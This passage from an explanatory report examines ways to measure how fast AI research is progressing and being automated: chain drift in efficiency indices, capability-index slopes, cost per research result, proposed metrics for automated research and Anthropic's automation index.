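Chaining can even show progress where there is none. For example, a developer might switch to a recipe that is four times as efficient at coding but half as efficient at writing, then return to the original recipe the next year. If coding has a weight of 80% in the first year's tests, the first link is 4^0.8 × 0.5^0.2, or 2.6. If writing has a weight of 80% in the second year's tests, the second link is 0.25^0.2 × 2^0.8, or 1.3. The chain shows a 3.5-fold gain even though the recipe is the same as at the start. Economists call this chain drift. Using the same weights in every link would prevent it here,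 and an occasional direct comparison over several years would reveal it.

Outsiders could build such a chain for open models. Building one for the leading companies' models would require training compute and recipes that only those companies have, but a company could publish its yearly gain without revealing either.

### The slope of a capabilities index

Measuring how fast a capabilities index rises does not involve old methods. It requires little beyond running the benchmarks and writing new ones, and outsiders can do it for any model they can use. But the result combines progress from software with progress from compute.

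Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows the strengths and limits of this approach. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

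The fourth measure, based on the machine learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers now train them. The acceleration may therefore be strongest on the kinds of tasks that developers train models to do. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

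The slope also depends on release dates. In some calculations, progress looks faster if a company releases models more often, an effect Epoch AI corrected for by interpolating between releases. Progress looks slower if a company holds models back. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration (1.9) was higher than the company's published figure (1.7) because it included newer, unreleased models that outsiders could not have counted. By December 2027 the gap between released and internal models could be wider, particularly if companies delay releases for safety.

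Tests may also run out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. Progress could look slow or spectacular depending on which end of that interval is used. Calculating software progress from the slope would also require a company to disclose how much its training compute grew.

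### Total cost per result

A company can also choose a research result and add up everything it spent to achieve that result, including salaries, agents, experiments and failed attempts. The result might be a 1% reduction in the compute needed to train a standard model. This measure works in all three cases because it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent had the idea. METR's expenditure horizon is a related comparison for one small training task.

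The difficulty is keeping both the prices and the result constant. Suppose a result costs $1 million in 2026, with $600,000 for staff and $400,000 for compute. In 2027, an equally difficult result costs $600,000, with $100,000 for staff and $500,000 for compute, including agents. The cost has fallen by 40%. But if computing prices fell by a third in the meantime, the 2027 compute would have cost $750,000 at 2026 prices, and the total at those prices fell by only 15%.

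Each 1% improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so the cost per result could rise even as researchers become more productive. Giving agents the same problem every year avoids this, as long as they have not learned the solution from their training data. Outsiders can measure the cost per result on public problems, but only the company has the pay data, internal compute prices and records of failures needed to measure it for the company's real research.

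### Metrics for automated research

The measures discussed so far track what the research achieves. The 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 focus on who or what does the research and how well people oversee it. One is the yearly gain in compute efficiency, and most of the others would help to show which of the three cases a company is in. Chan and colleagues also rate how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be.

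| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency gains | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

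Besides how compute is divided, Chan and colleagues propose tracking what share of research spending goes to compute and which actions agents may take without human approval. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from public profiles and part of the division of compute from public sources. Nearly everything else has to come from the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

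Each metric can mislead on its own. The number of researchers could stay high or even rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they still do something AI can't. Time tracking would show earlier if researchers stopped designing experiments and mostly reviewed the work of agents, but a change in company priorities could produce the same shift.

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI-led research, agent oversight and compute use. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company believes that any frontier developer could calculate the automation index from its own data and have a third party validate it. The index would help to distinguish assistance from work under human direction. But it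 can't show how much faster software improves, because a task that AI leads counts towards the index whether or not its result matters.

The list of actions that AI agents are permitted to take may be the best sign of a move from human direction to full automation. A company whose agents can start large training runs and choose research priorities without approval has handed over decisions that people still made in 2026. This would be true even if the company still employed its researchers and reported about the same efficiency gain as the year before.
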